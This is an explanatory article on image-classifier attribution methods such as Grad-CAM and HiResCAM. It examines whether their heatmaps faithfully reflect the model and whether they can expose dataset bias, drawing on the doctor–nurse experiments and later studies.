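# Do saliency maps such as Grad-CAM reveal dataset bias, and are they faithful to the model?

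## What saliency maps are and what detecting bias would require

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each region of an input image by its importance to a model's output. It is usually laid over the image in colour, with the highest-scoring regions in red. People use these maps mostly with image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a label such as "dog" or "pneumonia" to a photograph or scan. People can't tell why a classifier produced a particular label by reading the millions of numbers inside it, but a heatmap gives a partial explanation. Any procedure that produces the scores is called an attribution method. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heatmaps as the most common way to mark the important regions of an image.

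The best-known attribution method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented it as more faithful to the underlying model than earlier methods and as a way to find dataset bias. Dataset bias is a pattern in the training data that links a feature to a label but does not hold where the model will be used. Their example was a classifier that had learned to tell doctors from nurses by a gender stereotype. Faithfulness and bias detection are separate claims, and later work disputes both.

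### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, often three or five pixels wide, across the output of the layer before it. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the products. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The grid of results that one filter produces for an image is called a feature map. Some layers also shrink the grid, either by pooling (for example, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood) or by moving the filters two pixels at a time. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found in *Striving for Simplicity* that the larger steps could replace pooling without loss of accuracy. Feature maps in late layers are therefore coarse, but each cell draws on a large patch of the image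 and can respond to something like an ear or a wheel.

The end of the network combines the late feature maps into one score per class, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A final step turns these class scores into probabilities. Attribution methods generally start from the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen.

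The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to the image has one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these numbers in one backward pass through the layers.

### The attribution methods

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as one that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ importance scores. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000. The paper also points out that infinitely many sets of scores would fit, because there are $d$ unknowns and only one prediction to explain. Each method below is one way of choosing among them, and none is correct by definition.

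**Plain gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The map is therefore

$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

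with the largest value over the three colour channels standing for each pixel.

The approximation only holds near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no importance, even though $x$ alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

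**Gradient times input** produces the map $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. For a linear model without a constant term, this is exactly what each pixel adds to the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is encoded as zero, black pixels are always zero in the map, so a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will produce a map without the ball. Multiplying by the input can also add edges from the photograph that are not in the gradients.

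**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' own method adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the image $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

In the flat-function example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores over all pixels sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Completeness does not guarantee that each pixel's share is sensible. For example, black pixels still get zero when the baseline is black.

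**SmoothGrad.** Gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, which makes plain gradient maps speckled. Smilkov and colleagues averaged the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best to their eye, and beyond about 50 copies little changed.

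**Guided Backpropagation.** Springenberg and colleagues altered the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative:

$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[f > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0] \cdot R_{\text{above}},$$

where $f$ is the input to the ReLU and $R$ the signal on its way back to the pixels. The pictures come out remarkably sharp. But the result is no longer the gradient of anything, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted, and evidence against a class drops out.

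**Grad-CAM.** Where the other methods work at the level of pixels, Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, normally the last. It first gives each feature map a weight, the average of the gradient over all $Z$ cells of the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

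$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big).$$

Suppose a network had only two late feature maps, one that responds to floppy ears, with weight 0.5 for "dog", and one that responds to grass, with weight −0.2. A cell with activations 4 and 1 scores $0.5 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. A cell containing only grass, with activations 0 and 3, scores −0.6, which the ReLU changes to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, and found that without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than that class.

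For VGG-16, a network the Grad-CAM paper uses throughout, the Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Interpolation stretches the grid to the size of the image, so 196 values cover about 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. This stretching produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM pictures. A small hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray may take up one cell or less.

**Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to combine Grad-CAM's location information with Guided Backpropagation's fine detail.

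Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes LIME as fitting a simple, interpretable model that approximates the network near one input. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

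A map's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, and it applies equally to images. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

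A picture can look like a good explanation of a classifier's decision without depending on the classifier at all. An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, can produce such a picture. Given a photograph of a bird, it returns the bird's outline, with the beak and eye picked out. Anyone who expects a classifier to recognise birds by their shape could mistake this for a good explanation. But *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) stresses that an edge detector uses no model or training data. Its output would be the same if the classifier relied entirely on the sky behind the bird. The paper makes the comparison because some popular saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector.

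Asking people whether a map looks good therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Even if users perform better with explanations, that is little evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its answers.

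Judging saliency maps by their appearance is a bigger problem for detecting bias than for most other uses. When Smilkov and colleagues compared methods, they had no correct answers to score against, so they judged the maps partly by "visual coherence", for example whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. A faithful map of a model that relies on the background would fail that test. Choosing methods because they outline objects cleanly therefore risks rejecting the ones that would expose a bias.

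Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between models, tasks and even individual inputs.

### Bias in the data, reliance in the model, visibility in the map

The claim that heatmaps reveal dataset bias conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the dataset is biased, whether the model relies on the bias, and whether a person would see that reliance in a map.

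A standard example, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses throughout, is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them. That correlation exists in the world, and a model that has learned it will fail on a landbird standing in front of a lake. Other correlations exist only because of how someone collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature. The correlated feature, here the water or the signature, is the spurious signal. Anyone with the right annotations can find these correlations by counting, without a model or a heatmap.

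Whether a model relies on the spurious signal is a property of the model. It could ignore the lake and identify the bird by its bill and feet. In practice, models often rely on the spurious signal, because training only minimises errors on the labels and doesn't specify which features to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models favour signals that are simpler to learn, or less noisy, than the legitimate ones.

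Reliance has a direct test: change the signal and see whether the output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a number, the spurious score. They take images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the class $j$ tied to it, add the signal, and record how often the prediction switches to $j$:

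$$P\big[\, \hat{y}(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j \,\big].$$

A model can score close to 1 on this measure and still produce heatmaps in which nobody notices anything wrong. Whether someone notices a problem depends on the attribution method, the image and the person looking.

### The conditions for seeing a bias

A heatmap can show a viewer that a model relies on a spurious signal only if four conditions hold. The signal must be present in the inspected image and occupy a different place from the legitimate features. The map must be faithful to the model for that image, and the viewer must recognise that the highlighted feature is illegitimate.

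A heatmap can only mark what is in the image it covers, so an inspector who picks images at random may never see a signal the model relies on. To confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain it, and for the class it is tied to. Bacha and George's method instead marks the regions of training images that most influenced a given prediction. They report that it revealed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods had missed. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), a shortcut may not appear in every explanation even if the model exploits it consistently.

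A heatmap can isolate a biased feature only if that feature has a distinct place in the image, because the map shows which regions mattered but not what in them mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates this with bird species, where the maps highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, without showing whether colour, texture or shape decided the classification. A hospital tag is easier to isolate because it sits in its own corner. Skin tone is harder because legitimate features may also lie on the face. The type of scanner that took an X-ray, which one hip-fracture model relied on, has no obvious location in the image.

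The map has to be faithful at the signal's location, not just on average over the image. It can fail there by leaving out a tag that the model uses or by highlighting one that the model ignores.

Recognising bias in a saliency map requires knowledge that is not in the image. Highlighted water is an error if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but appropriate if the task is to classify them by habitat. In medicine, making this judgement takes domain expertise. Some signals also leave traces too subtle for people to see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) trained a second classifier to tell, from a heatmap alone, whether the map came from a model with a planted bias. On images of simple shapes, it was right about 80 per cent of the time when the planted signal was a small square, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did well even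 on images without the square, provided they belonged to the class tied to it. The maps therefore contained information about the bias, though often in a form that people could not perceive. This makes the presence condition less strict for a machine reader, but training one requires a supply of models already known to be biased or unbiased.

If any of the conditions fails, the heatmap usually looks fine, so a clean map is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. A bright spot on a hospital tag is better evidence of a problem, and covering the tag would show whether the model relies on it.

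### Suspected and unknown biases

The conditions are easier to meet when the viewer already knows which bias to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. If someone had warned her about tags, she could pick out X-rays that have one, compute maps for the arthritis class, and check whether they highlight the tag. The presence and recognition conditions would then be met, and only location and faithfulness would remain in doubt. But she could also test for the bias without a heatmap, by blanking out the tag and checking whether the prediction changes.

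Without the warning, she has to notice the tag among everything else the maps highlight, on images that may not contain it. This is the more common situation, because the spurious attribute is often unknown for a model already in use, as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) observes, and new annotations can be costly. A heatmap would also be most useful here. Tests on data from a different source can show that a model does worse on some subgroups, but not which part of the image is responsible. Achara and Manickam (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, note that researchers mostly use attribution maps for that.

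## The doctor and nurse experiment and its controlled repeat

The claim that Grad-CAM finds dataset bias goes back to a single experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues further trained a VGG-16 network that already recognised everyday objects to tell doctors from nurses. Their training images were the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on other images from the same search engine, but its accuracy was only 82 per cent at test time.

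Grad-CAM maps of the model's predictions highlighted faces and hairstyles. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a gender stereotype, which was consistent with its mislabelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results were skewed, with men making up 78 per cent of the doctors and women 93 per cent of the nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. The new model scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

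The maps were useful here because they gave a reason to count men and women, even if nobody had suspected a gender bias beforehand. But that count would have exposed the bias in the data even without the maps. Labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85 per cent of the search results.

Sorting the model's errors by gender would also have exposed its reliance on the bias. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP labelled 78.2 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 per cent of the male doctors. Unlike a heatmap, this check needs gender labels for the test images.

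The original experiment did not count how often each model's maps highlighted faces. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the original and rebalanced models' maps on three example images. In one, both models correctly classified a nurse, but the original model's map highlighted her face and the rebalanced model's map highlighted her short sleeves. In the other two, the original model misclassified a doctor as a nurse and its maps highlighted the face and hair, while the rebalanced model classified the doctor correctly and its maps highlighted the white coat and stethoscope. If the rebalanced model's maps also often highlighted faces, which three examples can't rule out, a highlighted face would be poor evidence of a gender stereotype.

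The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because Selvaraju and colleagues describe the test set for the 90 per cent figure as more balanced but do not make clear whether the 82 per cent figure came from the same images.

### Five models with known degrees of bias

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, repeated the experiment with models whose degree of bias they controlled. They downloaded pictures of doctors and nurses from Google image search, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and removed stylised images and pictures showing both a man and a woman. They then trained five classifiers, with a ratio of men to women among the doctors of 1:0, 3:1, 1:1, 1:3 or 0:1, and the reverse ratio among the nurses. Each classifier was an AlexNet pretrained to recognise everyday objects. AlexNet is an older and smaller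 network than VGG-16.

The models picked up the bias. The one trained only on male doctors and female nurses recognised 81.0 per cent of male doctors but 62.8 per cent of female doctors, and 77.5 per cent of female nurses but 57.0 per cent of male nurses. Tong and Kagal averaged the two gaps, 18.2 and 20.5 percentage points, to get their measure of unfairness, 19.4. This model scored 79.3 per cent on test images with the same skew as its training data, slightly better than the balanced model's 77.8 per cent, so an ordinary test on data from the same source would not have revealed the bias.

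Next, Tong and Kagal manually examined 200 Grad-CAM maps per model, 50 each for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses, for a total of 1,000. They called a map biased if the highlighted region significantly overlapped the face, head, hair or headwear specific to one gender. A hijab counted as a biased feature, but a surgical cap did not, because both men and women wear one. Maps that highlighted only clothing or a stethoscope counted as unbiased.

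| Men to women among training doctors | Unfairness (points) | Maps that look biased, out of 200 | Difference in errors among those maps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 38 | 59.6 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 40 | 15.7 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 32 | 10.8 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 36 | 17.6 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 38 | 39.3 |

Between the all-male-doctor model and the balanced one, unfairness fell from 19.4 to 2.0, but the share of maps that looked biased only fell from 19 to 16 per cent. The highest share, 20 per cent, belonged to the 3:1 model, which was one of the fairest. (The 2.0 is probably a slip. The averaging that reproduces the other four figures gives 4.0 for the balanced model, which would make it about as fair as the 3:1 model.)

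With only 200 maps per model, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is nearly four points if the two sets of maps are treated as independent samples.

### Why the maps need a baseline

Tong and Kagal's all-male-doctor model produced maps highlighting faces or hair 19 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for their balanced model. The first model is only about 1.2 times as likely as the second to produce such a map, so seeing one should barely change an inspector's mind about which model she has. Without the balanced model for comparison, she might take the 19 per cent figure to mean that gender drives about a fifth of the model's decisions.

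Tong and Kagal suggest treating the balanced model's rate as noise and correcting for it, but they add that this is impossible in practice without an unbiased model. To train one, the inspector would need data balanced for the relevant attribute, so she would already have to know which attribute that is. By then she could also measure the accuracy gap directly.

A highlighted face is also ambiguous in a single image. Two of the models that favoured male doctors highlighted the face of the same male nurse but labelled him differently. Another model strongly associated women with volleyball. Its map for a female basketball player centred on her face, but it classified her correctly. The maps showed where the evidence was, but not which label it supported or whether a different face would have changed the result.

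The maps became more informative when Tong and Kagal combined them with the model's errors. Among images with biased-looking maps, the all-male-doctor model misclassified 7 of 8 female doctors but 3 of 10 male doctors, and 8 of 11 male nurses but 1 of 9 female nurses. The error rates for the two genders differ by 59.6 percentage points on average, against 10.8 for the balanced model. This measure, in the last column of the table, tracks unfairness fairly well, although it puts the two most biased models in the wrong order. However, calculating it requires the correct occupation and the gender for every image, and anyone who has those can calculate unfairness without heatmaps. It is also based on about ten maps per group.

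Tong and Kagal froze the convolutional layers during training, which may have made the maps look more alike. For any given image, all five models had identical late feature maps, so their Grad-CAM maps could differ only through the weights on those feature maps. If the convolutional layers had also been trained on the skewed data, the biased models might have stood out more.

The rule for reading the maps is also open to question. Clothing can carry information about gender, so a map that highlights a nurse's uniform doesn't rule out that the model relies on gender. Tong and Kagal advise listing clothing among the features associated with gender, but in the doctor and nurse task they counted highlighted clothing as unbiased. In *Biased Attention*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) blacked out the faces in pictures of chief executives, engineers, nurses and teachers, then measured whether a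 network's internal representation of each picture was closer to its representations of men or of women. In convolutional networks trained on skewed data, stereotyped associations remained when the faces were hidden. Networks trained on balanced data showed even stronger associations when the faces were hidden, which Mandal and colleagues could not fully explain, so the result is only suggestive.

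### Several attributes at once

Tong and Kagal thought Grad-CAM was most useful when an inspector suspects several attributes. Reading one map takes about as much work as labelling one image for one attribute, so the maps save no work when there is only one suspected attribute. When there are several, the inspector can look only at what the maps highlight.

The controlled repeat used pictures of basketball and volleyball players. The training data linked basketball equally strongly to male players and to red jerseys. Most maps highlighted the jersey and shorts rather than the face or head, and jersey colour did cause the larger gap in accuracy. The maps correctly identified the stronger bias, but the effect of gender was hard to estimate from them. Someone who didn't already suspect the jersey bias might also have missed it, because a sports uniform seems a sensible feature for such a classifier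 to use.

Tong and Kagal also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept, defined by a set of example images, influences a model's prediction of a class. They used the concepts "man" and "woman", whose scores differed by 6.5 points for the balanced doctor and nurse model and by 32.5 to 44.0 points for the four skewed ones. TCAV therefore separated balanced from skewed training much better than the count of Grad-CAM maps did but, like that count, it was a poor guide to the degree of unfairness. The 3:1 model had a TCAV difference of 37.5 points but an accuracy gap of only 3.7 points.

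Overall, they concluded that explanations could detect only very strong biases. Tong's longer master's thesis on the same research, *Detecting Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), concludes more favourably that explanations help to detect bias in most scenarios, though they are noisy and poor at estimating how strong the bias is.

The evidence for both conclusions is limited. The published study, a short workshop paper, used one model for each ratio, so differences between the models may partly reflect chance in training. It reports no check on whether two people would classify the maps the same way. The results still show that biased-looking maps can be common in a balanced model, but the exact rates may not hold for other networks or tasks.

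### Later experiments with comparison models

Comparing a biased model's maps with an unbiased model's can make a planted bias easy to see. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) trained one pair of models on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, and another pair on similar pictures with a ball added to every cat image. They computed maps from all four models on images that included the ball and measured what share of each map's total importance fell on it. The share was about 5 to 10 per cent for the unbiased models. For the biased ones it was between 30 and 80 per cent, depending on the network and the attribution method. The increase was statistically significant for Grad-CAM and the three other methods they tested.

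The result differs greatly from Tong and Kagal's, but the ball was a much easier target than gender. It never overlapped the cat, it appeared in every cat picture during training, and it was not useful to the unbiased models. A doctor's face appears in most pictures of doctors, and even a balanced model may use it. Schaaf and colleagues also froze only the early layers, so the late feature maps could adapt to the ball.

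Even with a comparison model, heatmaps cannot measure every kind of unfairness. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise smiles in data where wearing a necktie was correlated with smiling. They compared its heatmaps with those of versions corrected for bias in different ways. They used Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, rather than Grad-CAM. Several corrections moved importance away from the necktie. One correction changed only the threshold at which the model's score counts as a smile and left the maps unchanged. Because the maps explain only the score, two systems can differ in how they treat groups and still produce identical heatmaps.

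The closest recent repeat of Tong and Kagal's design replaces the human reader with software. Mape, Lucero and Sy, in *BiasX*, trained 45 networks to classify faces as male or female, with gender ratios in the training data from 10:90 to 90:10. They used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and a face-mapping program that named each highlighted feature, such as the nose or lips. For each feature $f$ they calculated

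$$B_f = \left| P_f^{\text{female}} - P_f^{\text{male}} \right|,$$

where $P_f$ is how often the feature was highlighted in misclassified faces of that gender. The average over all features is the model's BiasX score.

The score stayed fairly stable as the training data became more skewed, while the gap in error rates between men and women rose sharply. The correlation between the two measures was −0.138, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mape and colleagues take this to mean that their score measures something that error rates do not. It could equally mean that the score does not respond to the bias they introduced.

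Balanced models scored 0.117 on average, which Mape and colleagues interpret as inherent bias. But an average of absolute differences is above zero whenever the data contain any noise, so this score doesn't establish inherent bias. The experiment is also an imperfect repeat, because the label was gender and facial features were legitimate evidence for it. Mape and colleagues chose their network partly because its heatmaps were easy to interpret, which favours heatmaps that look plausible over ones that are faithful to the model.

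*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* offers a partial solution to the missing baseline. Its method scores concepts inside a network rather than regions of an image, and the paper tests it on biased and unbiased models trained on coloured digits. No concept in the unbiased models scored above 0.7, even when the inspection images were biased. Concepts that scored above 0.7 in the biased models were, on average, strongly aligned with the planted bias. An inspector could therefore apply this threshold to a new model without training an unbiased version for comparison, provided that the threshold also holds for her data.

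## Why Grad-CAM can highlight regions the model ignores

Some maps from Tong and Kagal's balanced classifier highlighted faces or hair. The classifier may have used them, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted them even though they had no effect on the score. The second is possible because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even when the network treats different cells of that map differently.

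### The effect of averaging

Consider a network with one late feature map of two by two cells. Its final layer multiplies each cell by that cell's own weight and adds the products. Suppose that for some image the activations $A$ and the weights $w$ are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 4 + 0 \times 0 = 6$, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The bottom row could contain any numbers without changing the score.

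The gradient of the score with respect to each cell is that cell's weight, so the average gradient is $(3 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1$. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The heatmap is therefore brightest at the bottom-left cell, which the network ignores, and only half as bright at the top-left cell, which produced the entire score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 6 at the top left and 0 everywhere else.

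If the bottom-left cell contained a hospital tag, this error would lead someone auditing the model for bias to conclude wrongly that it relies on the tag, even though masking the tag would leave the score at 6.

Averaging can also hide a bias. Suppose the feature map responds to printed letters, and the network has learned to treat letters in the top-left corner, where one hospital puts its tag, as evidence of pneumonia and letters elsewhere as evidence against it. The weights might be 3 and −3 in the top row and −2 and −2 in the bottom row. An X-ray with a tag activates only the top-left cell, with a value of 2. The score is again 6, all from the tag. But the average weight is −1, so Grad-CAM gives the tag a value of −2. The ReLU changes this to zero, so the map is blank and the inspector misses the bias.

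Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to this averaging step. Multiplying a feature map by one number preserves the relative sizes of its values and either keeps or reverses all their signs, so the result can't represent a network that uses a feature in one place and ignores it in another. Real networks have hundreds of late feature maps, so some of these errors may cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

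### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging:

$$H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k \Big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two grids cell by cell. It needs the same single backward pass as Grad-CAM.

For some networks, Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raise the class score. The network must end in one fully connected layer, meaning a layer that gives every cell of every feature map its own weight, and the map must come from the last convolutional layer. The proof is short. In such a network the score is

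$$S_c = b + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k,$$

where $b$ is a constant that is the same for every image. The gradient with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is $w_{ij}^k$. Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's value for cell $(i,j)$ is therefore $\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k$, which is exactly what that cell adds to the score. The values of all the cells sum to $S_c - b$.

If more layers follow, neither method has such a guarantee. A later ReLU can make a cell's gradient zero even if the cell made a large difference to the score, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' flat-function example, so HiResCAM can miss a feature the model relies on. But in any network, if a cell cannot affect the score, its gradient is zero and HiResCAM leaves it blank, whereas Grad-CAM may still highlight it.

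The networks in the doctor and nurse experiments, VGG-16 and AlexNet, normally end in three fully connected layers. Averaging the gradients could therefore have highlighted the wrong regions in both experiments.

To measure the difference between the methods, Draelos and Carin adapted two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, so that each ended in one fully connected layer. They trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, and calculated the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the cells. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was zero, but this adds no evidence beyond the proof, because in these networks the HiResCAM map is the true contributions.

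They then had five crowd workers compare the two heatmaps for each of 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had produced which. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80 per cent of the answers rated Grad-CAM as more focused and 13 per cent HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They were therefore more plausible than HiResCAM's, despite being less faithful to the model.

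Two examples from Draelos and Carin show how this can mislead an audit. In a photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM suggested that the model had used only the plant, whereas HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the scene. An inspector using Grad-CAM would have missed the model's reliance on the surroundings. The other example was a model that detects abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, so an inspector using Grad-CAM could wrongly suspect that the model relied on areas outside the lungs. Draelos and Carin chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either error occurs.

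### Networks in which averaging does no harm

Many later networks, including standard ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, average each feature map down to one number before the final layer. This step is called global average pooling. If a single linear layer follows it, the score and its gradient are

$$S_c = b + \sum_k w_k \Big( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \Big), \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

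Every cell of a feature map now has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. Both methods generalise an older one, CAM (class activation mapping), which weights each feature map by $w_k$. Their map here differs from CAM's only by the constant factor $1/Z$, which disappears when the software rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1.

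Suppose the network in the worked example had instead averaged its feature map and multiplied the result by 4. The average of 2, 0, 4 and 0 is 1.5, so the score is again 6. The gradient is 1 in every cell, so Grad-CAM again returns the feature map unchanged. This time the map is correct, because the bottom-left cell adds 4 to the score and the top-left cell adds 2. Both networks have the same feature map, score and Grad-CAM map, but the Grad-CAM map is correct only for the second. An inspector can't tell from the heatmap whether it is correct and has to check how the network computes the score from the feature map.

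The equivalence holds only at the last convolutional layer. Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid but brings the averaging problem back, because further convolutions then lie between the feature maps and the pooling step. HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to earlier layers either.

Overlooking pooling can make Grad-CAM seem more reliable than it is. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, converted malicious programs into images and trained networks to recognise each program's family. Their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed by an average of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the size of a rounding error. Their network used global average pooling, which is enough to make the two maps identical. The layers after pooling receive only the average of each feature map, so every cell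 in a feature map has the same influence on the output. This holds for feature maps of any size, although Bhavikatti and Stamp attributed the match to the small size of theirs (7 by 7 cells). The match therefore isn't evidence that Grad-CAM would agree with HiResCAM in a network without pooling. It also doesn't establish that the maps are faithful, because this network had an extra layer after pooling, which put it outside HiResCAM's guarantee.

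### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on networks that cannot use part of the image. They first proved a theorem about a very small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew all the other weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive at every position where the image is not completely black, including the half the network ignores. Their lower bound on this value increases with the brightness of the image at that position and with the number of filters.

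The theorem applies only to untrained networks. With random weights centred on zero, the weighted total at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU changes the negative totals to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents it from highlighting the ignored half, but not that it will highlight the whole half for any particular network.

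The theorem also covers only networks with a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend this restriction by noting that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But the theorem doesn't cover ordinary ResNets, because they pool each feature map before the linear layer, whereas the theorem's network gives different positions different weights.

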